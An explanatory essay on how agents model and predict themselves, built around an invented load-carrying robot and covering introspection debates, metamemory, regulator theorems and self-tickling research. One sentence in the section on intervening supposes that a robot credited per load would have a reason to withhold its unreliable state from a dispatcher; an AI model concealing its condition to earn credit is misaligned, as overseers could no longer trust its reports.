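# Agent self-modelling: control through self-prediction, and the case for privileged self-access

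## What it means for an agent to model itself

Self-modelling is an agent's use of a model of itself. An agent is anything that takes in information and selects actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Agents that plan usually use a model of their surroundings, which might cover where the walls are, what a tool does and how people tend to behave. Some agents also have a model of their own body, habits or inner workings, and can use it to predict how they will move or react.

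Several fields study self-modelling. In robotics, *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the process by which an animal or machine learns to predict its own dynamics, so that it can try out behaviour internally instead of in physical trials. Philosophers of mind approach the subject through introspection, roughly the capacity to find out about one's own mental states. More recently, researchers have borrowed the term and begun to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for this capacity.

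This work addresses two questions. The first is what an agent can do with a prediction about itself that it could not do with information about the world alone. The second is whether an agent is better placed than anyone else to know its own workings, and if so, why. Answering one question does not answer the other, because an agent could benefit from a self-prediction that an engineer gave it, and it could also have excellent access to its own states but no use for them.

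### A robot that drops things

This section defines its terms using an invented robot that carries loads through a building. Its builders wired it to drop its load and back away when it detects a loud noise, but it does not always react. Each morning a random routine sets an internal register to "jumpy" or "calm", with equal probability, and the setting lasts all day. The robot reacts on 80% of its trips through a noisy workshop on jumpy days and 10% on calm days.

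Dropping the load is a *programmed response*, a reaction to some kind of input that a system's design or training has given it, whether or not the system represents that it reacts this way. Reflexes are programmed responses, and so are the habits a neural network acquires in training. *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making* (2023), a paper on octopuses and their relatives, groups reflexes, instincts and well-learned actions as cases where input is tightly linked to action. It looks for signs of a mind in cases where that link breaks and the animal weighs what it senses against earlier information before acting.

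To react to noise, the robot must separate loud from quiet. A circuit behind the microphone is in one state above a certain volume and in another below it, and the robot's grip depends on which state the circuit is in. This is a *discrimination*, an internal difference that tracks a difference in the world or in the system itself, and on which behaviour can depend. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish (2023) write in *What forms could introspective systems take?* that a device can sort its inner states into "this type and that type" without characterising either. The robot's circuit likewise separates loud from quiet without any concept of noise or danger.

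Suppose the builders stop there. The robot has the response but doesn't represent having it. Noise trips the circuit, the register sets the odds, and the grip opens. The route planner works from a floor plan, and neither represents the fact that this machine drops things when there is loud noise. So the planner sends the robot through the workshop whether the robot is jumpy or calm that morning. The register doesn't help, because it is the condition itself rather than information about the condition, and only the grip controller reads it. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a richer creature in a similar position, a "minimal mind" with perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection, and ask what an engineer would have to add.

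Developmental psychologists call a step of this kind *representational redescription*. The process is central to *Beyond modularity*, a theory of how children's minds develop, and it turns information that is merely in a cognitive system into explicit knowledge available to that system. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, welcomed the same idea in work by Clark and Karmiloff-Smith and agreed on the need for a model of a mind that enriches itself by representing again what it has already represented.

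### Adding a model of the response

The addition to the robot can be tiny. The builders run a wire from the register to the planner and store two numbers in the planner, 0.8 for jumpy and 0.1 for calm. The planner now has a *self-model*, a representation of the system's own states, dispositions or mechanisms that the system can use to predict itself. The planner uses it to make a *self-prediction*, a forecast of what the system will do, sense or compute, now or in a supposed situation. For example, it can make a forecast for a trip through the workshop while the robot is still at the charging station.

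Self-models in robotics are usually learned, and most concern the body. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had simulated robots move at random, then trained a network on the recorded movements to predict the body's next state from its present state and a motor command. A planner used this self-model to practise walking, and later reused it to practise jumping with no new movement data. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey, sketches a broader architecture with a body schema (a representation of the body's own pose), a sense of which body is one's own, and a sense of agency. The sense of agency is built from forward models, which predict the result of a command, and inverse models, which find a command for a desired result. An agent can also model its own ignorance. In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), one model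 predicts the world and a separate self-model predicts how large the first model's errors will be. The agent chooses the actions for which it expects the largest errors.

It matters whether a self-model covers a *standing disposition*, meaning how the system generally tends to respond, or a *current state*, meaning the condition it is in now. An engineer who has watched the robot for a year can say that it drops its load on 45% of noisy trips, the average of 80% and 10%. That figure is correct for the year but far off for any given day, when the rate is either 80% or 10%. Someone who knows the register's setting can tell which rate applies.

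In *first-order control*, an agent chooses actions using only information about the world, such as taking the stairs because the corridor is blocked. In *higher-order control*, it uses information about its own states or responses to change, block or plan around those responses. The robot might lock its grip before entering the workshop, or go around the workshop on jumpy days if dropping its load would be worse than taking the detour. People often do this too. Kammerer and Frankish give the example of someone who notices a strong temptation to overeat or start an argument and moves away from the source.

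It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of control an agent is using. If the robot's map marks places where loads have ended up on the floor, and the planner avoids them, the robot goes round the workshop using information about the building. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, raises the same difficulty about a creature trained to call out when it sees red. When it sees a red apple, it could be responding to the apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. The essay suggests that the difficulty may be partly conceptual, since one representation may represent both. For the robot, at least, there is a clean test. If flipping the register changes the route while the workshop stays as noisy as before, the planner is using information about the robot.

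Passing that test does not require much of a self-model. A wire that makes the planner take the detour whenever the register reads "jumpy" would pass, and by the definition above it is already higher-order control. But the wire can only trigger the detour, while the two stored probabilities also let the planner make decisions that nobody wired in advance, such as whether to take a second, fragile load or leave it for tomorrow.

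A *bounded agent* has limited time, memory and computation, as every real agent does. The question about self-knowledge matters because of these limits. An observer with unlimited computing power and a complete, up-to-date copy of the robot's circuits could work out everything that can be known about it. In practice, observers and robots can use only the information they can get and process before the next trip.

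### Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection

Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as any process that gives a system a representation of its present mental states which it can use for "online behavioural control", meaning the regulation of what the system is doing now.

The *target* must be the system's own current mental states. "Current" here has a broader sense than in the contrast above, covering inactive long-term memories and standing beliefs as well as passing perceptions and moods. "Mental" also includes analogues of beliefs and emotions that roboticists might posit in their machines. The system does not have to represent these states *as* mental. One of the paper's imaginary creatures, the "controller", represents its own states only as abilities to affect the world. When it faces an aggressive stranger, it notices that it can no longer walk straight or talk back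 but can still flee, whereas a person would notice fear. A robot that represented its jumpy setting only as "no carrying through the workshop today" would be introspecting in the same way, if a register can count as a mental state.

The process must also *represent* those states. Kammerer and Frankish leave open what mental representation is and whether the resulting representation resembles a belief or a sensation.

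Finally, the information must be available for *use in control*. It need not be used, and they allow that some of what people find out in meditation never is. But they assume that it reaches the wider system, so that it can be used in reasoning. A reading of the register that never left the grip controller would not meet this condition.

They deliberately made the definition broad. Theorists disagree about how human introspection works, and a definition built on privacy, authority or a first-person point of view might carry human peculiarities into the study of animals, machines and aliens. Their definition covers both inner monitoring and interpreting oneself with the same everyday psychology one applies to friends. It excludes a scientist who forms beliefs about her own mind by applying a theory to behavioural data or brain scans because, they hold, this method would not usually supply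 information in time to steer behaviour with present technology.

Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, finds this definition far too loose. He compares it to "bistrospection", his invented term for any process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. He says nobody could study the possible forms of bistrospection, because the cases have nothing in common worth studying. He also denies that the definition excludes scientists who study themselves. Just as Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself, a researcher could gather evidence about her own unconscious mental states and act on it, and the words "usually" and "present technology" do not rule her out. Stoljar would restrict introspection to *conscious* mental states and to a *distinctive* process, one that differs from the perception and inference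 people use to learn about other people's conscious states.

Stoljar seems right about the scientist. The loose definition would count her as introspecting if her brain scanner were fast enough, so it excludes her because of the speed of the process and not its kind. But the loose definition is better for asking whether agents know themselves better than others know them, because Stoljar's assumes part of the answer. Anything that introspects on his terms already has a way of learning about its own states that differs from how it learns about other minds. This comes close to what philosophers call *peculiar access*, a method that others cannot use on those states. Either definition leaves open whether such a method is also more reliable than an outsider's while using no more computation, which would make it *privileged access*.

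### Logs, mirrors, feedback and consciousness

A robot can build a self-model from a log of its past actions, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the log shows that the robot dropped its load on its first trip this morning. Given the even odds at the start of the day, and assuming that trips are independent once the setting is fixed, the chance that the robot is jumpy rises to 8 in 9, and the chance of a drop on the next noisy trip rises from 45% to about 72%. If the first trip had gone safely, the chance of a drop would have fallen to about 23%. A robot that does this arithmetic has a self-model, but it has no advantage over a janitor with the same log, and before the first trip the log contains nothing about today.

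Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, makes this point against an experiment on language models. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), had a model write a text and then estimate its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choice is. Zakharova compares this to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from the paragraph whether its writer was anxious. The person may well answer correctly, but any other reader could reach the answer in the same way. She concludes that the model is inferring from past behaviour, which doesn't count as introspection even on the liberal definition. That conclusion is debatable, since Kammerer and Frankish explicitly allow self-interpretation, but her observation that the evidence is public still holds.

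Recognising oneself in a mirror is another distinct ability. In *Self-supervised Body Image Acquisition Using a Deep Neural Network for Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), an artificial agent learns to predict what it will see as it moves, and distinguishes its own body from the rest of the scene by how predictable the input is. This tells the agent which thing in view is itself, but not what it will do when someone starts a drill. Conversely, the carrying robot could predict its own startle response without a camera.

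Feedback on an agent's output comes after the fact, so the agent can use it without forecasting anything. If a sensor in a robot's gripper signals that the load has gone, the robot can stop and pick it up. Zakharova describes a network of thermostats that monitor the rooms of a house, adjust to one another and send readings to the owner's phone. She argues that nobody would call this introspection, and that a definition centred on monitoring and control has trouble explaining why not. A self-model can still be built from feedback, though. In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga describes a 2010 design by Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans in which one network learns a perceptual task by reproducing its input. A second network compares that input with the output, unit by unit, and uses the pattern of mismatches to place a high or low bet on the first network's answer.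 In ordinary training, an error only adjusts a network's connections. In this design, another part of the system can also read the error and act on it, which is why Dołęga describes the information as useful *for* the system and not merely stored in it.

Self-modelling does not require consciousness. Some philosophers would object that only conscious systems have genuine mental states, so other systems have nothing to introspect. Kammerer and Frankish reply that we could coin a new word for states that play the same role without experience, and study those instead. Both think that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, is an illusion, but their reply does not depend on that view. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses the answers to questions about her own mental states without any experience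 of looking inward. The essay leaves open whether this should count as introspection, but it would count as self-modelling, provided she could use her guesses to predict what she will do next.

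## How self-predictions can guide behaviour

A self-prediction can change what an agent does only if the agent compares it with a goal and can act on the difference. Memory researchers have described this loop in detail, because students go through it whenever they decide whether they have revised enough. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide the mind into two levels. Learning and remembering happen at the *object-level*, and the *meta-level* holds a model of what the object-level is doing. In *monitoring*, information from the object-level updates the model. In *control*, a signal from the meta-level starts, continues or stops a process at the object-level. Control itself returns no information, so without monitoring an agent could not tell whether its commands had worked.

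### The monitoring and control loop

Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam. She first sets a "norm of study", the level of mastery she needs now to recall an item in the exam, allowing for forgetting. After studying the item, she judges how likely she is to recall it in the exam, which is a self-prediction. If her judgement falls short of the norm, she studies the item more, perhaps with a different method, and judges again. Once her judgement reaches the norm, she moves on.

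The carrying robot, which drops its load on 80% of noisy trips on jumpy days and 10% on calm days, can go through the same steps. The planner reads the register, looks up the drop rate, works out how that rate would affect the delivery and, if the result is bad enough, changes the route or locks the grip. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* places Nelson and Narens's account in a line of work that treats behaviour as a cycle of testing for a discrepancy, acting to remove it and testing again. Unlike a plain feedback loop, which responds to an existing discrepancy, the robot's planner responds to one that would arise if the robot carried on unchanged.

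The loop depends on the quality of the forecast. Nelson and Narens report an earlier experiment in which students studied a set of items until they were sure they could recall all of them, and then recalled only 49%. People can misjudge their later recall by relying on what is still in short-term memory, which will be gone by the exam. Preliminary results suggested that students predicted their recall better if they waited briefly before judging. A bad forecast still affects behaviour, since a student who wrongly feels ready stops revising just as a well-prepared one does. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection as an imperfect measuring instrument whose errors are worth studying because people act on them.

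There is also some doubt about the comparison step. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) class Nelson and Narens's account as a "discrepancy reduction" model, in which learners work to close the gap between what they know and what they want to know, and report that such models appear unable to explain more recent data. Working on the widest gap would not always be sensible either, because a student may have no hope of learning that item before the exam and would do better to study others.

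### Ways of intervening

An agent that foresees an unwanted reaction can avoid whatever triggers it. In Kammerer and Frankish's example, a person tempted to overeat moves away from the food because she predicts that she will give in if she stays and knows that she would regret it. Without this prediction, the temptation would only push her towards the food. They add that someone who knows from past introspection that she is fond of unhealthy food may adopt a policy of avoiding places that serve it. The policy rests on a standing disposition, so she can follow it without checking how she feels that day, but she will also stay away on evenings when going would have done no harm.

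She can still break the policy at the restaurant door. *Binding oneself in advance* takes that option away. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. He needs to predict his own decisions as well as his feelings, since he wouldn't need the ropes if he expected to choose well. The robot's planner could similarly strap the load to the frame at the charging station, with a buckle that only the receiving clerk can open. But the strap would also hold in an emergency in which the robot ought to drop the load.

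An agent can instead meet the trigger and *block* the response, as when the robot locks its grip at the workshop door. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) discusses fast "alarm" mechanisms that make an animal or robot freeze or flee before slower reasoning has finished. These may rely on crude pattern matching, which sometimes sets them off for no good reason. In Sloman's account, a higher layer called meta-management decides when an alarm may interrupt other activity. One way to do this is to adjust the threshold an alarm must pass, which *changes the strength* of the response without removing it. With a higher threshold, the robot might hold on to its load through the noise of a drill but still drop it after an explosion.

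People also change the strength of their reactions by training. Sloman mentions learning not to react in some frightening situations, and learning to limit the harm such reactions do when driving a dangerous vehicle. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) argues that deliberate strategies for controlling one's own mind become automatic with practice. If so, practising higher-order control can make it unnecessary. A learner driver may have to anticipate her flinch and suppress it, but with experience she may stop flinching and no longer have a reaction to predict.

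*Opting out* is useful when an agent expects to do badly at a task. In some experiments animals can decline a difficult perceptual judgement, and some use this option well. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, warn that this need not involve any representation of the animal's own uncertainty. The animal might be reacting to the stimulus, opting out when it is faint or ambiguous. A more informative test measures how long an animal will wait for a reward after choosing. If it waits longer when it was right, its waiting tracks its own accuracy from trial to trial. But the evidence that led to the choice could also determine the waiting time directly.

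Language models and other generative systems can also abstain, hand a question to someone else or look for more evidence. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) count monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. By that standard, a confidence score that can't be used for either purpose is only a diagnostic reading.

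The same reasoning applies to deciding how long to think. Computer scientists study this under the name metareasoning, which weighs the time and other resources a computation takes against its likely benefit. In human memory, for example, Nelson and Narens report that people can judge fairly accurately whether they will be able to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, and can do so faster than they can recall the answer. A quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer comes to mind is relying on such a judgement. Someone who predicts that they won't remember can look the answer up without first trying to recall it.

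Finally, an agent can choose what to *reveal to others*. Kammerer and Frankish note that a system might share or withhold information about its mental states to affect how others behave. The robot could tell a dispatcher that today is a jumpy day, so the crockery goes to another machine. A robot that earned credit for every load assigned to it would have a reason to withhold that information. But honest reports do not always help. Fleming and colleagues describe experiments in which two people judged visual contrasts and conferred when they disagreed. Partners about equally sensitive to contrast did better together than either did alone, but conferring did harm when one partner was much more sensitive than the other. The harm was smaller when partners marked their confidence on a scale instead of talking.

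### What a self-prediction is worth

Suppose a delivered load scores 10 and a dropped load scores nothing. Taking the workshop route subtracts 1 from the score, and taking a quiet detour subtracts 3. A planner with no self-model calculates 10 − 1 = 9 for the workshop and 10 − 3 = 7 for the detour, so it always chooses the workshop. Jumpy and calm days are equally common, so the robot drops 45% of its loads in the workshop and averages 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5.

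If the planner has only that 45% figure, it calculates that the workshop is worth 4.5 and takes the detour, which is worth 7, every day. If it can read the register, it takes the detour on jumpy days, when the workshop would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and uses the workshop on calm days, when it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

| What the planner knows about the robot | Jumpy day | Calm day | Average payoff |
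|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Workshop: 1 | Workshop: 8 | 4.5 |
| Average drop rate | Detour: 7 | Detour: 7 | 7 |
| Today's register | Detour: 7 | Workshop: 8 | 7.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the average rate, the crudest piece of self-knowledge, which adds 2.5 per trip. Reading the register adds another 0.5.

Let *p* be the chance that the robot drops its load in the workshop. The workshop route is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1, or 9 − 10*p*, and the detour is worth 7, so the detour is better when *p* is above 0.2. For a load of any value, the robot should take the detour when *p* times the load's value is more than the extra penalty for the detour, which here is 2. For a load worth 40, the threshold is only 0.05, so the robot should take the detour even on calm days.

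A self-prediction is therefore useful only if it changes a choice and the improvement outweighs the effort of making the prediction. Suppose the planner cannot read the register but has a log of a safe first trip this morning. From the log, it estimates the chance of a drop on the next trip at about 23%. This is a better forecast than the yearly average, but it doesn't help on that trip because the chance is still above the 20% threshold, so the robot takes the detour anyway.

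The value of reading the register is the average payoff from making the best choice on each kind of day, minus the payoff from the best single choice for all days. Here it is (7 + 8)/2 − 7 = 0.5, so if each reading took time or energy worth 0.6, the planner would do better to ignore the register and always take the detour. The readings also have to be reliable enough. If they are correct with probability *q* on both kinds of day, the workshop's expected payoff after a reading of "calm" is 8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q*, which exceeds the detour's 7 only if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86%. A reading that was right 80% of the time would carry information about the robot but would not help the planner choose between these routes.

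The value of reading the register also depends on the alternatives. It makes no difference if the detour's penalty is below 2, when the robot should take the detour every day, or above 9, when it should never take it. The reading is worth most, 1.75 per trip, when the penalty is 5.5 and a planner that knew only the average rate would have no reason to prefer either route. A low-penalty way to block the response can also make the reading unnecessary. If locking the grip always worked and carried a penalty of 0.5, the robot could lock it every day and get 8.5. The planner or its designer would still need to know that the robot had this reflex, but not whether the robot was jumpy that day.

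### Layered control without a self-model

A system can have several layers of control without having a self-model. In 1973 the psychologist William Powers described behaviour as a hierarchy of feedback loops. Each loop compares what it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference, and higher loops act by setting the targets of lower ones. For example, a loop that controls the position of the hand sets targets for loops that control the muscles. The higher loop does not have to predict how the muscles will respond, because it can keep adjusting their targets until the hand reaches the right position.

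The roboticist Rodney Brooks's *subsumption architecture*, from 1986, consists of layers that run at the same time and connect sensing to action. Higher layers can override the outputs of lower ones. Sloman cites it as an example of layered control. He argues that adding a mechanism to adjust an existing controller is often simpler than designing a single controller for every circumstance.

An engineer could fix the carrying robot by adding a layer that cancels the signal to drop whenever the gripper holds a load and the path ahead is clear. It would block the reflex about as well as a grip lock, but it would use information about the load and the path. By the definition used here, this is still first-order control, even though the layer controls one of the robot's own responses. The layer could not compare the drawbacks of holding on with those of a detour, or warn a dispatcher in the morning.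 The engineer would have to add a separate mechanism for each.

Feedback also can't act until something has gone wrong. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with a cow, whose brain increases heat production only after its blood temperature falls. But if someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cause of the coming change. Acting early is valuable for a robot carrying crockery, which may break everything with its first error. But the cow shows that acting early does not require a self-prediction either, since its nervous system responds to the cold air and does not have to represent how the body would react.

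### Does good control require a self-model?

Conant and Ashby's *good regulator theorem* is narrower than the claim people often cite it for, that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it. In their setup, the system is in some state *S*, the regulator makes some response *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

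The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes gave different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could shift some probability towards whichever of those outcomes was already more common overall. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread and their entropy lower, so the original regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and keeping only one of them doesn't change the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator is thus one whose response is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). This function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

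They acknowledge that other regulators could be just as successful without being models in this sense, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex. Their measure of success is also odd for most purposes, because a robot that dropped every load would have an outcome entropy of zero and count as perfectly regulated.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects mainly to the theorem's use of the word "model". The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a device that just copied the state to its output could qualify as a model. The bare wire that triggers the detour on jumpy days would also count as a model of the register, because its output is a function of the register's state. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the robot has anything it could use to answer a new question about itself.

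This weakens part of the case for Nelson and Narens's loop. They cite Conant and Ashby as showing that the meta-level needs a dynamic model, something like a mental simulation, to bring a process from one state to a goal state. The theorem, however, is about making outcomes predictable, and a fixed table of responses would satisfy it. People may well have mental simulations, but the evidence has to come from psychology.

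Wentworth also set out conditions under which a regulator must keep a real model of the system it regulates. Information has to arrive at different times, so that the regulator must store some of it. Storage has to be scarce, so that an optimal regulator keeps no more than it needs. The later information has to determine which decision problem the regulator faces, and the possible problems have to be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would matter in at least one of them. Under these conditions, an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must retain, in some encoding, the probabilities of the system's possible states given the earlier information.

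The robot's planner needs more precise self-predictions when the robot's tasks vary. If every load is worth 10 and the routes never change, the planner needs to store only whether the chance of a drop is above or below 20%. If the robot might later have to carry a load worth 5 or one worth 40, the threshold could be 40% for the first and 5% for the second, so the planner needs something closer to the probability itself.

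A newer theorem drops the requirement that the regulator be optimal and simple. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensory input. But these beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent, and they may be trivial. The result also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its temperature steady, but the model is still of the *environment*, so on this account good self-regulation does not imply having a self-model.

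Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a much more broadly competent agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their agent can pursue many different multi-step goals, and its chance of success is always at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out how its environment behaves. They were responding in part to Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations.

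The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a planner must commit in advance to either at most *k* drops or more than *k* drops in 100 noisy trips on calm days. A competent planner picks the more likely option. If the drop rate is 10%, it switches when *k* is about 10, so the switching point gives the drop rate. In general, if the true probability of a change is *P* and the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For *P* = 0.1, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 4.5 percentage points. Nobody can recover such a model from the choices of an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in the next step. Even a competent agent may have missed rare events.

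These results concern models of the world, but the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn inside a machine. If the planner is the agent, the grip and the register are part of its environment. A planner that met the theorem's conditions for long delivery jobs would then have to encode how often its own grip opens on each kind of day. That is information about the robot's own response, though it may be spread through the planner's choices rather than stored as a separate component. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which here includes the register, and that it never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

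Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of tasks. One of his results covers situations that look the same when the agent chooses but belong to different hidden "regimes", as jumpy and calm mornings do for a planner that cannot see the register. If one of two bets is clearly better in one regime and clearly worse in the other, an agent whose memory does not distinguish the regimes must do worse than it could have. Nayebi measures this loss as a share of the best achievable success. If we apply his measure to the robot's payoffs, a planner that takes the detour every day loses one eighth on calm days, because it gets 7 when it could have had 8.

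This is the payoff rule in reverse. If the register changes which route is best, the memory of a robot that does nearly as well as possible must differ with the register's setting. If the detour's penalty were less than 2, the register would never change the choice and the robot could ignore it. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its tasks never test. When the tasks do test for the difference, the robot must distinguish jumpy days from calm ones to succeed. The theorem doesn't depend on how the planner gets this information, so a robot whose engineer phoned in the register's setting every morning would do just as well as one that received it through a wire.

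## Predicting one's own movements and reactions

The simplest self-predictions concern the body's own movements. Turning the eyes sweeps the scene across the retina, and walking makes noise, so an animal needs to separate the effects it causes from events in the outside world. One long-standing theory is that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, an *efference copy*, and uses it to predict what the movement will feel, look or sound like.

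### How the comparator works

A forward model uses the copy to make this prediction. A *comparator* then subtracts the predicted sensation from the actual one. If the difference is small, the brain treats the sensation as self-produced. A large difference is a sign of an outside cause.

The carrying robot could use the same arrangement. Suppose its startle reflex responds only to sound power above 10 units, a quiet corridor contributes 5, and the robot's own motors contribute 6 at full speed. The total is then 11, so the robot can startle itself. Its builders could fix this by sending a copy of each speed command to a forward model, which predicts the motor noise, and subtracting that prediction from the measured sound. At full speed the model predicts 6 units, so only the corridor's 5 reach the reflex. A drill that adds 8 units raises the remainder to 13, so the robot can still react to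 outside noises. But if a worn bearing raises the motor noise to 12, the remainder is 5 + 12 − 6 = 11, and the robot will react to its own bearing as if it were an outside noise until the forward model learns the new value.

*Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes two comparisons the brain makes in human movement. Before a movement, the brain compares the predicted outcome with the desired one, so it can correct the command without waiting for feedback from the limb. Afterwards, it compares the predicted sensation with the actual one and damps the part of the sensation that matches the prediction.

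They suggest that people are aware of their goals and of the predicted movement, but not of the commands or the fine corrections. In one experiment they cite, people drew a straight line on a screen without seeing their hand. Because the feedback was false, they had to move the hand well off a straight path to keep the line straight. They succeeded, but afterwards didn't know that their hand had strayed. An agent's self-model can therefore be good enough to control a movement even if the agent can't report what the model contains.

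### Why people can't tickle themselves

Tickling is a convenient test because the same touch feels different depending on who causes it. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an early tickling machine used by Weiskrantz and colleagues. People felt the least tickle when they moved the device themselves and the most when another person moved it. The tickle was intermediate when their hand moved with the device without a motor command from them. Both the motor command and the feeling of the moving arm therefore seem to help reduce the tickle.

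Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, used two robots to control the touch more tightly. People moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement on their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting alone. The experimenters also used the robots to delay the touch by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. They report that the touch felt more tickly as the delay grew, although none of the participants noticed any delay. The left hand's movement still caused the delayed touch, but the touch arrived later than the forward model predicted.

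The prediction also seems to be specific about place. When the experimenters changed the direction of the touch relative to the hand's movement, the touch again felt more ticklish. *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch* describes that result and adds an experiment in which participants pressed a button and felt a tap, either immediately or half a second later, on the finger directly beneath the button or on a nearby finger. On the finger beneath the button, an immediate tap felt weaker than a delayed one, and this difference was significantly larger there than on the nearby finger.

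Ratings of ticklishness are subjective, but people also misjudge force. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* describes a task in which people feel a force and then try to reproduce it. They push harder when they press directly on themselves than when they use a robot, as we would expect if self-made pressure feels weaker.

An alternative explanation is that moving briefly dulls touch. In *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, people made tickling movements on themselves while someone else tickled them. They felt less ticklish and took longer to make a sound. A comparator that subtracted only the predicted touch should not have weakened the other person's tickling, so the paper favours a more general inhibition. People also feel an outside stimulus as weaker when a cue signals that it is coming, and the timing of self-made touches is always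 easy to predict.

A brief general dulling of touch could explain why a delayed touch is more ticklish, since the touch might arrive after the dulling has worn off. It less easily explains the results of *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*. Participants moved a stylus with one hand and felt two touches on the other forearm, one immediate and one delayed by 150 milliseconds, then chose the more ticklish. After exposure to the delay, they chose the delayed touch less often. The period of reduced sensitivity must have shifted with experience, as it would if a forward model had learned the new timing. Prediction and general inhibition may both contribute.

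### From movement to thought

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force makes their movements. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The neuropsychologist Chris Frith proposed in 1992 that a faulty comparator could cause such experiences. In Blakemore and colleagues' version, the patient intends a movement and carries it out correctly but is not aware of its predicted result, so he doesn't feel that he started it. They add that his belief system must also be faulty, because an odd sensation alone does not explain why someone concludes that aliens are moving his arm.

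The tickling method gave this account some support. Healthy people felt self-produced touch as weaker than touch from an outside source, as did patients with neither delusions of control nor auditory hallucinations, but patients with either symptom did not. Patients with delusions of control also failed to make rapid corrections that depend on the limb's predicted position, but had no difficulty correcting errors by sight. These findings link the symptoms with poor self-prediction, but do not show whether poor prediction causes the delusions.

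Frith also applied the model to thoughts, because some patients believe that other people put thoughts into their heads. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action (2025)* reviews the objections to this step, then tries to defend it. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher points out that an arm can move because someone pushes it, so a check on who moved it is useful, whereas thoughts are one's own by default. It's also unclear what predicting a thought would involve. If I consciously predict that I will think "the tram is late", I have already thought it. John Campbell suggested that an unconscious comparator might keep a train of thought coherent, but Gallagher replied that conscious monitoring already does this.

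The symptoms are also hard to explain with the comparator model. Everyone has unexpected thoughts, yet people rarely conclude that someone else is thinking them, so failing to predict a thought can't be enough to make it seem like someone else's. And a broken comparator should affect all of a patient's thoughts, but inserted thoughts often come in short episodes and concern particular themes or people.

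The 2025 paper answers that these objections assume a separate module that makes forecasts about thinking. It proposes instead that one representation both predicts and produces a thought, as a vague sense of where the thought is going becomes more definite. A thought that comes out of nowhere creates a prediction error, but the person still feels like its author if the brain can absorb the error. Inserted thoughts arise when particular errors persist. This account avoids the regress by removing the separate forecast, which is what made the comparator a model of *self*-prediction. It may be right about schizophrenia, but it gives little reason to think that people know their own thoughts in advance.

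### Dennett's iterated expectations

Reactions such as laughing, flinching or wanting to pick up a baby are easier to predict than thoughts, because expecting an urge is different from having it. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) argues that people constantly predict such reactions and mistake the predictions for something else. The paper develops a commentary he published in 2013.

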